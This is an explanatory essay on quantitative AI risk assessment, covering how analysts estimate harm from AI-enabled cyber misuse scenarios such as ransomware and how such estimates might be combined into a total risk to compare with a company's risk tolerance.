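# Combining AI risk scenarios into one total to compare with a risk tolerance

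## What a total-risk figure is and why decision-makers want one

Quantitative AI risk assessment estimates in numbers how likely an AI system is to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. Its most direct use is in helping a company decide whether to release a trained model as it stands, add safeguards first, or hold it back. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down.

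*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the sequence of steps that risk managers in older industries usually follow for such choices. An organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe it would be, and compares the result with the level it set at the start. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards until it is acceptable. Following these steps for a release decision requires two numbers in the same units, a risk tolerance and a total risk. The risk tolerance is the most risk that a decision-maker or a society is willing to accept, stated in units of harm and likelihood. The total risk is the combined risk from all scenarios, modelled or not, that the release would create or change.

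A scenario describes a chain of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm. The scenarios analysts model tend to be narrow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which amateur hackers use fraudulent emails to trick staff at financially attractive organisations, and another in which the most capable state hackers use malware that keeps changing its form to spy on targets of interest to governments. The same AI model could play a part in both, and in many others that nobody has written down.

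### Risk as a list, a curve or a single number

The usual way of putting scenarios into a common form comes from nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario then becomes a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

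R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row stands for a category. "Pipe break", for instance, covers breaks of many sizes. Kaplan and Garrick ask analysts to define the categories so that no event falls into two of them.

A list of several hundred triplets is hard to act on, so analysts summarise it. Kaplan and Garrick use a curve. They sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst, to get the chance of suffering at least each level of damage. The table below does this for one year of an imaginary system, using made-up figures.

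| Harm in the year | Probability | Chance of at least this much harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.779 | 1 | $0 |
| $10 million | 0.2 | 0.221 | $2 million |
| $200 million | 0.02 | 0.021 | $4 million |
| $10 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | $10 million |

Plotting the first column against the third produces the risk curve. The best-known early examples appeared in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment that plotted numbers of deaths against their frequency. Because the probabilities are uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick then replace the single curve with a family of curves, which let a reader make statements such as "we are 90% confident that harm of this size or worse happens no more often than this."

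The other summary is the sum of the last column, $16 million. This is the expected annual harm, which is the harm in each possible outcome of a year, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up across all outcomes. Some authors equate it with risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuously monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified period.

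Kaplan and Garrick thought that definition misleading. In the table, more than 60% of the $16 million comes from an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and no year on the list costs $16 million. A second system that did $16 million of damage every year would have the same expected annual harm, but few regulators would treat the two alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly argues that the expected value suits a decision-maker who cares about average losses, but not one who is risk-averse and gives more weight to the extremes.

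Despite these objections, people still use a single number because it is convenient. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use expected harm as the basic quantity for cyber and biological misuse. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. They do this with and without AI assistance, then add up the differences across all routes. Risk curves are harder to combine, because the chance of a very bad year depends on whether several things go wrong in the same year. Koessler and colleagues describe risk tolerances of both kinds, some set as a single value and others as a different likelihood for each level of severity. They found the second kind much more common among regulators, at least where the harm is deaths.

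### Limits on capability and limits on risk

AI companies already have thresholds, but most are not defined in terms of risk. A capability threshold, for example, is a limit on what a model can do. OpenAI published one in 2025, reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, that applies when a model can automate cyber operations from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In the template given by Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation has had limits of this kind for decades. Under US guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

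The same capability can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people want to misuse an AI model, how skilled they are, and how well their targets defend themselves. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk model. They argue that the risk model's output has to be in units of harm and likelihood before anyone can base a decision on it.

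Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the limit in terms of risk. A company can then measure cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, so it does not accidentally treat one more strictly than the other. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But a company may still be tempted to understate the estimate itself, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough to leave plenty of room for that. For this reason, and because even honest estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them.

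Kaplan and Garrick raised an older objection to the idea of an acceptable level of risk. They wrote that no risk is acceptable when considered in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even a risk below some limit is not worth taking if the same benefit is available more safely. Koessler and colleagues partly answer this objection by letting benefits influence the limit, so that a more useful technology gets a looser one. But the adjusted limit does not help a company choose between two versions of a model that both meet it. Staying under a limit is best treated as a minimum condition for release, and the company still has to compare the alternatives.

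The risk tolerance that a total would be compared with mostly does not exist yet. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the lack of widely agreed criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, found that no major jurisdiction had publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

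### All the harm, or the harm that one release adds

A limit also has to specify whether it applies to all the harm of a given kind or only to the increase that a particular model causes. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Any limit on total cybercrime harm that was tight enough to constrain one company would have been breached before that company's model existed. The usual approach therefore separates the baseline risk (the risk without AI assistance) from the uplift (the increase that AI assistance brings). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some companies already express their tolerance as the increase over the risk that existing models and other technologies pose.

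Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be expressed in absolute units, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. An extra $100 million a year in cybercrime losses, however, would be one five-thousandth of the central estimate, far too little to detect in a total that uncertain. Nobody could therefore confirm from global losses alone that a release had stayed within a limit of that size.

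The choice of baseline can greatly change the total. Barrett and colleagues compare a world with no significant use of AI against one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it, which measures what AI as a whole contributes. A company deciding on a release wants to know what one more model adds when attackers can already use others, and that may be much less. But if every developer measures only from the models already on the market, ten releases in a row could each add $90 million, stay under a $100 million limit, and together add $900 million. Koessler and colleagues don't settle which baseline is right, but they warn against including models that competitors are expected to release, since each company might then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

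### Why a limit on the whole cannot be checked against a part

Suppose a company has a limit on total risk but has estimated only some of the scenarios that contribute to it. If the limit covers all harm, the sum of those estimates is a minimum for the total, because no scenario can contribute less than zero. A sum above the limit therefore shows a breach, but a sum below it shows very little, since the missing scenarios could contribute any amount. If the limit covers only added harm, the sum is not a reliable minimum, because AI may help defenders as well as attackers, and some of the missing scenarios could lower the total.

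The size of a limit therefore has to match the set of scenarios it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall. Koessler and colleagues conclude from this example that the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be. If the regulator had compared the estimate for debris alone with the combined limit, a launch could have produced more than three times the debris risk that the old rule allowed. Koessler and colleagues also note that the EU AI Act requires both the remaining risk from each hazard of a high-risk system and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable.

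*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method that the non-profit SaferAI developed and tried out on cyberattacks. The paper's limitations section says, under "Total Risk", that decision-makers would ideally have one number to compare with risk tolerance levels. But the team found that a scenario needed a great deal of detail before anyone could credibly estimate it, so they "had to sacrifice some breadth for depth". They leave it to future research to cover more of the possible harms.

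This is slightly at odds with the rest of the paper, where Murray and colleagues present their results as something a decision-maker can compare with risk thresholds. They also state that models meant to inform a release decision must represent a sufficiently large part of the possible risks, but they do not say how large is sufficient. Their results can be compared with a limit for the particular scenario they modelled, if somebody has worked out what that limit should be. Comparing them with a limit on total risk takes further steps.

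An invented example shows how many. A developer is considering whether to release a model, and its limit is that the release may add no more than $100 million in expected annual harm. Its analysts have modelled three scenarios. They estimate that the release would add $40 million a year through ransomware attacks on mid-sized companies, $25 million through payment fraud by email, and $10 million through theft of customer data for extortion. The sum is $75 million, which is below the limit. For that to show that the release is within the limit, all of the following would have to be true:

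1. Each of the three figures is a credible estimate of what this release adds. The analysts need a method for a single scenario that outsiders can check.
2. The three scenarios are a sensible selection. Somebody has to survey the possible harms and decide which ones deserve a detailed model, given that each model takes a lot of expert time.
3. The figures can be added. Ransomware gangs often steal data before they lock it, so the $40 million and the $10 million may partly count the same attacks.
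4. Everything outside the three scenarios adds no more than $25 million. Put another way, their coverage, the share of total risk that the modelled scenarios account for, is at least three quarters. If it were one half, the total would be $150 million and the release would break the limit.
5. The limit and the estimates refer to the same kinds of harm, over the same period and from the same baseline. A biological weapon that takes several years to build, for example, would do no damage within a twelve-month window, however much the model had helped.

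## Estimating one scenario in enough detail to be credible

In the invented example, the developer's analysts estimated the added harm from ransomware at $40 million a year. Someone who doubts that number can only challenge it if the analysts show how they reached it. Murray and colleagues propose six steps for doing this, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack. The team asked a panel of human experts how AI would change the risk for only one of the nine, an organised criminal group holding a small company to ransom. For the other eight, the team used language models in place of the experts.

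### Describing the attack and dividing it into steps

The method starts by describing who attacks whom, and how. The attackers are about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend, which puts them at the third of five levels on a scale of hacking operations from the research organisation RAND. They work as affiliates, carrying out attacks under the name of a larger ransomware operation. Their target is a company with 75 to 250 employees, $10 million to $50 million in revenue and fairly basic security. They break in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy the company's data and encrypt the originals. They then demand a ransom, about $100,000 on average, and threaten to publish the data.

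The scenario is deliberately narrow. The team treated ransomware against companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion as a separate scenario, because those companies defend themselves better and attackers demand ransoms around ten times as large. An expert estimating the risk from ransomware in general would have to average over both scenarios.

The second step turns the description into a formula:

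Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI could change them for different reasons. It might draw in people who could not previously have carried out such an attack, or it might let existing groups work faster.

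The probability of success needs the most work. The team divided it up using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining entry or stealing passwords. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, and dropped it if another step already covered the same failure. An attempt succeeds only if every remaining step does, so the probabilities multiply:

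P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here sᵢ means that step i succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given that". For example, the chance of spreading through a network applies only to attackers who have already got in and gained the access they need. In practice the experts estimate each step given only that the previous one succeeded, which is enough as long as nobody reaches that previous step without passing the earlier ones.

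Some steps can succeed by more than one route. If attackers can try both A and B, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If trying one rules out the other, the model represents the step as a choice between them.

In the third step, the analysts estimate every quantity for a world without useful AI. They draw on police and government reports, past cases and statistics from security companies. A specialist then reviews the estimates. The main probabilities for the ransomware scenario are as follows.

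| Step | What the attackers have to do | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the company's systems | 60% |
| Execution | Run their own code there | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Impact | Encrypt the files | 80% |
| Financial theft | Get the company to pay | about 30% |

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives an 11% chance that an attempt gets as far as encrypting the files. Including the sixth gives about a 3.3% chance that it ends in a payment. The team starts from about 200 groups of this kind. If each made ten attempts a year (an invented number), there would be about 65 payments a year.

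The individual figures are uncertain. The team estimated 50% for execution, with a range from 20% to 90%. It drew on a security company's report that 6% of its alerts concerned suspicious scripts, a survey suggesting that about half of companies had advanced detection software, and general arguments about how small companies defend themselves. Neither the report nor the survey gives a success rate, and the team warned that the "source material is weak". Better data are hard to find because attackers rarely publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks at all.

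### Testing a reviewer with false figures

With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the specialist who reviews the baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by changing three of the twelve probabilities he had to assess and rewriting the reasoning to match. They warned him that the scenario might contain false figures but did not tell him which ones.

They raised the figure for execution from 50% to 85%. He thought this was probably a little high and suggested 60%. They raised privilege escalation from 70% to 90%, which he also called a little high. They cut the figure for collecting the company's files from 90% to 25%. He didn't expect this step to be much of an obstacle, since attackers who get about 60% of the data they want can often still use it for extortion. Each comment put him closer to the original figure than to the false one. Murray and colleagues conclude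 that, at least for cyberattacks, the review process works as planned.

One person's response to three figures is weak evidence for that conclusion. A reviewer who notices only half of all false figures would still catch all three one time in eight. This person also knew to look for false figures, which reviewers normally don't, and two of his three objections were mild. The published comments cover only the three altered figures, so readers cannot tell whether he would also have called some of the nine genuine ones "a little high".

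Even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer agreed with the team, and both could be wrong in the same direction. The team acknowledges a related problem in its ordinary reviews, where seeing a finished model may pull a specialist's own estimates towards it. One remedy it suggests is to have several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

### Asking nine experts what AI would change

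The fourth step is to choose a way to measure how capable an AI model is. The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that researchers had reported for a reward. The team paired each quantity in the scenario with one of these benchmarks, and the human experts considered five tasks from each benchmark, in order of difficulty.

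The questions all had the same form. Suppose an AI model can reliably solve a given task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. If the criminals had full access to it, how likely would they be to break in? The answers link each level of capability to a level of risk, and analysts can reuse them when a new model comes out.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. The team ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest and found that the best agent for which it had results in late 2025 had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To place this agent on the scale, the team added up these ranks, which gives 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks add up to less than that. The run ends at task 14, with a total of 105. The model therefore treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, 12 of which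 it had failed, and unable to solve tasks 29, 35 and 41, which it had solved.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first answered alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. They also wrote down their reasons. The group then met online for a discussion led by experienced forecasters, and afterwards each expert answered again alone, without having to agree with the others.

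The scenario has ten risk factors: the six probabilities in the table, the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the ransom, and the cost of recovery. Each expert estimated all ten at five capability levels, which took 50 estimates per round, or 400 across all experts and both rounds. The team had already reduced the number of estimates by leaving out steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could hardly improve them.

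The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly level. The team points out that part of this may be arithmetic, since a 60% chance of breaking in cannot rise by more than two thirds, but the number of attackers could grow tenfold. This doesn't make the probabilities less important. If AI pushed all six to 100%, successful attacks would become about 30 times as common.

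The experts' written reasons explain some of the spread. Several doubted that AI would bring in many new attackers, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is being accepted as one. LockBit, a well-known ransomware operation, had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without an affiliation by reusing old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. On the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI could save a great deal of technical work but were unsure whether gangs would want to attack more often and draw more attention. The probability of getting paid was one of the most disputed. Some experts thought better stolen data and more persuasive messages would raise it, while others thought payment depended mainly on company policy and professional negotiators.

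The team also tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew that their colleagues disagreed. It used a rank correlation, where 1 means that distance from the average and width of range always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently made little allowance for the possibility that they were wrong. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, seemingly because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every capability level of one factor.

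The nine answers are also stronger evidence if the experts reached them independently. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the standard use of IDEA treats experts' judgements as independent. These nine experts had seen the same baseline and discussed their answers before the final round, so any agreement among their answers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be. They were also those willing to give up several weeks, and the team calls them a convenience sample.

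### From fifty answers to one figure

The sixth step combines the answers by simulation. For each factor, the analysts fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual damage. It repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's answers together, so a pessimist's high estimate of the number of attackers is multiplied by the same pessimist's high estimate of their success rate.

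For quantities, the curve's mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the value at its peak. In an invented example, if an expert's best guess is 200 attackers and the curve runs from 150 to 600, the mean is about 258. The mean is above the best guess because 600 is much further from 200 than 150 is.

The same happens across experts. If eight of them implied damage of $50 million and the ninth implied $1 billion, the average would be about $156 million, roughly three times what the other eight implied. The team found that the mean of the real results lay above the middle half of the distribution, so the expected annual harm depended heavily on the highest answers. One alternative is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* warns that such schemes often give all the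 weight to a very small minority of experts, or even to one.

The resulting range is also easy to misread, because it reflects how unsure the experts are about averages but leaves out how much damage varies from year to year. Being 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion does not mean expecting damage to exceed $1 billion in nine years out of ten. Murray and colleagues promise in their abstract statements about the probability of annual damage above some amount, but the simulation they describe supports only statements about the average. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because their approach probably underestimates the total when rare attacks cause most of the harm.

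To estimate how much risk a release would add, a company would run the risk model once for the best AI that attackers already have and once for the new system, then subtract the first result from the second. If both systems fall on the same one of the five capability levels, the difference is zero unless the analysts interpolate. The calculation assumes that defenders change nothing in response and that criminals get past any safeguards, so a company that had invested in safeguards would need to add a factor for how often they work.

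The team does not yet recommend using the exact numbers to make decisions. For now, the $40 million in the invented example is better read as a summary of what some experts believe, given a particular formula, than as a measurement.

### How finely to divide a scenario

The analysts could have stopped at the four terms of the formula, or divided each step into the specific methods a hacker might use. Murray and colleagues give reasons for more detail and for less.

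Narrow questions are easier to answer. An expert giving a single probability for the whole attack must think about web security, network design, backups and negotiation at once. Someone who knows how small companies set up their networks can answer a question about lateral movement more directly. Narrow questions also match the available evidence better, because benchmarks tend to test particular skills.

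A detailed estimate also lets people see where they disagree. In the ransomware study, the argument over new attackers came down to whether technical skill or acceptance by an established gang keeps people out, which researchers could investigate by studying how gangs recruit. Two experts who had given only their totals, $50 million and $500 million, would not have known to discuss it. Finding the disagreement does not necessarily settle the total, however. Across all nine scenarios, the team found that fixing the value of any one of the four main terms would still leave much of the uncertainty.

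The most serious drawback of detail is that real attackers have more options than the model includes. An expert who estimates how often a gang gets into a company can draw on experience of how often gangs get in by any method. If the analysts ask instead about two or three listed methods, the calculation leaves out success by any other method. Engineers often deal with this by adding a "leak" term, a small probability that something outside the diagram brings about the same result. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which tends to underestimate the chance of success.

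Experts may also interpret the same narrow question differently. In the workshop, some of the widest disagreement about probabilities concerned lateral movement, which is how attackers spread through a network. They can do this by exploiting technical flaws or by tricking employees, and a fairly weak AI model could help with the tricking but probably not with the technical flaws. One expert may have been thinking of phishing messages and another of a chain of software exploits. If the analysts combine a success rate that assumes one route with a cost estimate that assumes the other, the result may not describe any attack that could happen.

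Small errors can compound too. An analyst who sets each of the six probabilities 10% too high, in relative terms, overstates the product by 77%. Independent errors would partly cancel out, which is one reason to divide a problem up, but a tendency to overrate what AI can do would raise all six estimates.

Murray and colleagues' rule is to keep dividing a scenario until an expert can estimate each part, and to stop when having to choose the parts would add more error than dividing removes. This usually happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. For example, outsiders often don't know what methods the most capable state hackers use, so the team leaves "initial access" whole. Some questions are still complicated. An attacker may move between machines several times in one attack, and the expert has to give one probability for all of those moves together.

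### Asking for the annual damage directly

When SaferAI summarised the work online, a critic questioned whether the experts should be answering narrow questions at all. The critic suggested giving them a full description of the AI model and its capabilities, then asking for the median annual damage. The experts could still explain their reasoning and build their own models, but their final estimate would take priority over a figure from someone else's formula.

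The critic's main reason was that the formula leaves out things that could change the answer completely. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If companies lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and attackers will run out of easy targets. Governments might step in. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. An expert asked to estimate the total can take all of this into account, however roughly.

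The team replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer and that their answers were easier to bring together. The critic thought this was a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow fact but still disagree about annual damage, they must disagree about how the facts combine. The organisers then settle that question with their formula, and the agreement in the survey hides the disagreement.

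In a hypothetical case, two experts agree that a new AI model would double the number of attempts each gang makes and double its chance of success, if nothing else changed. The formula gives four times the damage. The first expert expects companies to respond quickly, so that damage rises by only half. The second expects the profits to attract new gangs and thinks damage will rise eightfold. Both could still give identical answers about attempts and success, because those questions hold everything else fixed. The formula also includes the number of attackers, but an expert who estimates this number from the AI model's technical ability alone will miss the effect of higher profits.

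The team had a better reply about what the disagreement means. Experts who give different totals may be thinking of different attacks, and nobody can tell this apart from a real difference of opinion. Narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to consider the same attack. A formula also lets the team work out which factors contribute most to the risk, which a company choosing safeguards would want to know.

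But the team wasn't sure whether the gain from asking easier questions remains after combining the answers. It agreed that assuming a fixed response from attackers and defenders was probably the biggest weakness of the current models, and that two benchmarks were a thin basis for judging what an AI model can do. It also accepted that letting experts picture different scenarios might be useful for averaging over many assumptions, but said it had not tested this. It would like to ask both kinds of question and use the direct answers to correct the formula, but has so far lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts.

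Research on judgement gives the team's approach a little support. The team cited a textbook that points to three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, as evidence that people give better estimates when they divide a problem into parts. The team noted that these studies are old and may not carry over to models like its own. In the ransomware scenario, the experts also have to guess how criminals and companies will react to technology that neither has used before. Even if all their answers were correct, a formula with the wrong structure would produce a wrong total.

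*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), a later study, looked at a question closer to the critic's worry about how attackers respond to incentives. It compared two ways of forecasting whether someone will act. Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated how likely the person thought success was, and how likely success would have to be before the person would act. If the person thinks success is clearly more likely than it has to be, they should act, and the direct forecast should be close to 100%. Participants' direct forecasts often did not fit their other answers, and the fit improved only slightly when they had a chance to revise them.

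So the two methods can give different answers even when the same person uses both, and thinking through the parts does not reliably make the answers agree. The study measured only whether people were consistent, so we don't know which of their answers was more accurate. This is a problem for the team's plan to correct the formula with direct estimates, because a large gap between the two would show that something was wrong but not which one to change.

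Direct questions have a clear advantage for estimating a total because they aren't confined to a narrow scenario. An expert could estimate the damage from all cybercrime at once. But the critic's median would be the wrong quantity to compare with a limit on expected annual harm. When a distribution is as lopsided as the one from the nine experts, the median can be far below the mean because it barely reflects the small chance of enormous losses. Experts would have to estimate the whole range of outcomes, which is harder to do well.

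The best way to settle the dispute would be to ask both kinds of question about the same scenario and see which came closer to what happened. The narrow approach has an advantage in such a test because annual damage is hard to measure. The current cost of cybercrime is so uncertain that a forecast of the total could be badly wrong without anyone being able to show it. Murray and colleagues suggest smaller tests, such as publishing predictions before a controlled experiment measures how much AI helps attackers. One of their models for criminal groups at this level also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine data theft with encryption. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see in their own records. Connecting it to AI would still be difficult, since AI models and criminal tactics both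 keep changing.

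## Covering more scenarios and what it costs

The ransomware estimate took nine experts several weeks and covers one kind of attack on one size of company. A limit on total risk covers every kind of attack, so the developer in the invented example has to consider whether its three scenarios are a sensible selection and how much work it would take to add more. SaferAI's team had to answer similar questions when it chose which cyberattacks to model.

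### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The team described an attack by its actor (who carries it out), its target (who suffers it) and its vector (how it happens). It started from existing lists for all three: RAND's five levels of hacking operation, government lists of critical sectors such as energy and healthcare, and seven attack types from researchers who analysed real incidents. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations, which fits five levels, 16 sectors and seven types.

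The team did not go through all 560 and reject 551 of them. It first merged the sectors into four groups, putting banks and hospitals together, for instance, because criminals attack them for similar reasons and in similar ways. It also rewrote the attack types. Phishing is only one step in an attack, so the team and its advisers wrote out longer sequences that end in a loss. They then applied four rules, which appear in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*:

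- favour attacks that historical data show to be common;
- drop unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure;
- keep only attacks that AI would noticeably help with;
- drop scenarios that are very similar to others.

Four cybersecurity experts commented on successive versions of the list, which ended up as follows.

| Scenario | RAND level | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
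| Invoice fraud | 1 (amateurs) | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the details on a genuine invoice |
| Data theft | 2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data | Buying stolen login details, then threatening to publish data |
| Sale of stolen logins | 2 | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing emails that install password-stealing software |
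| Denial of service | 3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic for hours or days |
| Ransomware, small company | 3 | Companies with money or valuable data | Breaking in through a web application, then copying and encrypting data |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | As above, but larger | As above |
| Sabotage, small facility | 4 | Critical infrastructure | Moving from office computers to industrial controls |
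| Sabotage, large facility | 4 | As above, but larger | As above |
| Espionage | 5 (the most capable states) | Government, defence and communications | Stealing data with malware that keeps changing its form |

These rules suit a study of how AI helps hackers, but they make it harder to calculate a total. The rule about AI's help is reasonable if the limit covers only added harm, but it removes scenarios that belong in the total if the limit covers all harm. Even for added harm, many small increases can matter. If 500 discarded scenarios each added $100,000 a year, they would use up half of the $100 million limit in the invented example.

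The same rule makes the nine scenarios atypical. The team picked them because it expected AI to help the attackers, so scaling them up to represent all cyberattacks would probably overstate AI's effect on the other attacks.

Dropping similar scenarios saves work, but their harm still has to be counted. A ransomware attack on a hospital may be similar enough to one on a law firm for one model to describe both, but the total would need to include the losses from both.

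The list also has gaps under the team's own classification. One of the four groups of targets, transport and emergency services, has no scenario. The most capable state hackers appear only as spies, although they could presumably sabotage infrastructure too.

### Why the nine cannot simply be added

Adding up estimates gives the total only if every loss falls into exactly one category. Kaplan and Garrick say that no event should belong to two categories, but the categories must also cover every event. Dividing cybercrime by the size of the victim would meet both conditions if one estimate covered organisations with fewer than 75 employees, another covered those with 75 to 250, and a third covered all other victims, including individuals.

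The nine scenarios are representative examples, each standing for a larger group of attacks. To get a total from them, analysts would need to know how much larger:

Total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉

Here rᵢ is the risk in scenario i, and wᵢ is the risk in the whole group divided by the risk in that scenario. In the invented example, the release adds $40 million of harm a year through ransomware attacks on mid-sized companies. If these companies account for a quarter of the added ransomware harm, the weight is 4 and ransomware alone adds $160 million a year, which exceeds the limit. Murray and colleagues list working out how each scenario relates to its broader category as a step in setting a risk threshold, but they do not estimate the weights.

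Statistics on past losses may give the wrong weights, because AI may not raise losses by the same proportion in every part of a group. The two ransomware scenarios have similar attackers and methods and differ mainly in the size of the victim. Yet in the team's models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage to small companies and lowered it for large ones. The fall is probably partly an artefact of how the team made the estimates, as explained below. But an analyst who had modelled only the small companies and scaled up could not have known that the large ones might differ.

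Scenarios can also overlap. In the stolen-login scenario, one to three people send phishing emails that install password-stealing software, then sell the stolen logins on criminal marketplaces. At that point, the victim has lost little more than the cost of cleaning its computers. More serious harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords to break in. The team therefore estimated how often buyers would use the logins in a successful ransomware attack and what the attack would cost, and included that cost in this scenario.

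Suppose thieves steal logins from 2,000 companies a year, and buyers use 3% of them in ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each. That makes 60 attacks and $60 million in damage. Suppose a second model covers all ransomware attacks on the same companies and estimates the damage at $200 million. Adding the two gives $260 million, but the companies lose only $200 million to ransomware, because the second figure already includes the first.

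In the study, the ransomware scenarios start with a flaw in a web application, so by definition an attack that starts with a bought password belongs only to the stolen-logins scenario. Analysts also have to apply this definition in their estimates. If they use statistics that include every way of getting in to estimate how often gangs attack, they will still count some attacks twice.

The team suggests connecting the models. The number of working logins from the stolen-logins model would feed into the ransomware model, and the harm would be counted only there. This would take more work than it sounds because buyers can use the same logins for other purposes, and the data theft scenario also starts with bought logins. The team modelled only ransomware, so the stolen-logins scenario can count some harm twice and leave other harm out.

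### Making each scenario broader

Analysts could cover more risk with the same number of models by making each scenario broader, but SaferAI says broader scenarios are harder for experts to estimate. For example, a scenario about professional criminals attacking companies represents more of the total risk than one about a single company with known defences. Analysts can choose the number of steps separately, since they could divide either scenario into two steps or twenty.

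*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a very broad estimate. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

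A question like this covers every pathogen and every kind of attacker, so nobody has to add up separate routes or avoid counting an attack twice. If each such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would be 1,200 expected deaths a year, which a company could compare with a limit. But the figure doesn't show whether the extra risk comes from amateurs or trained groups, which a company would need to know to choose its safeguards. It also leaves out smaller outbreaks.

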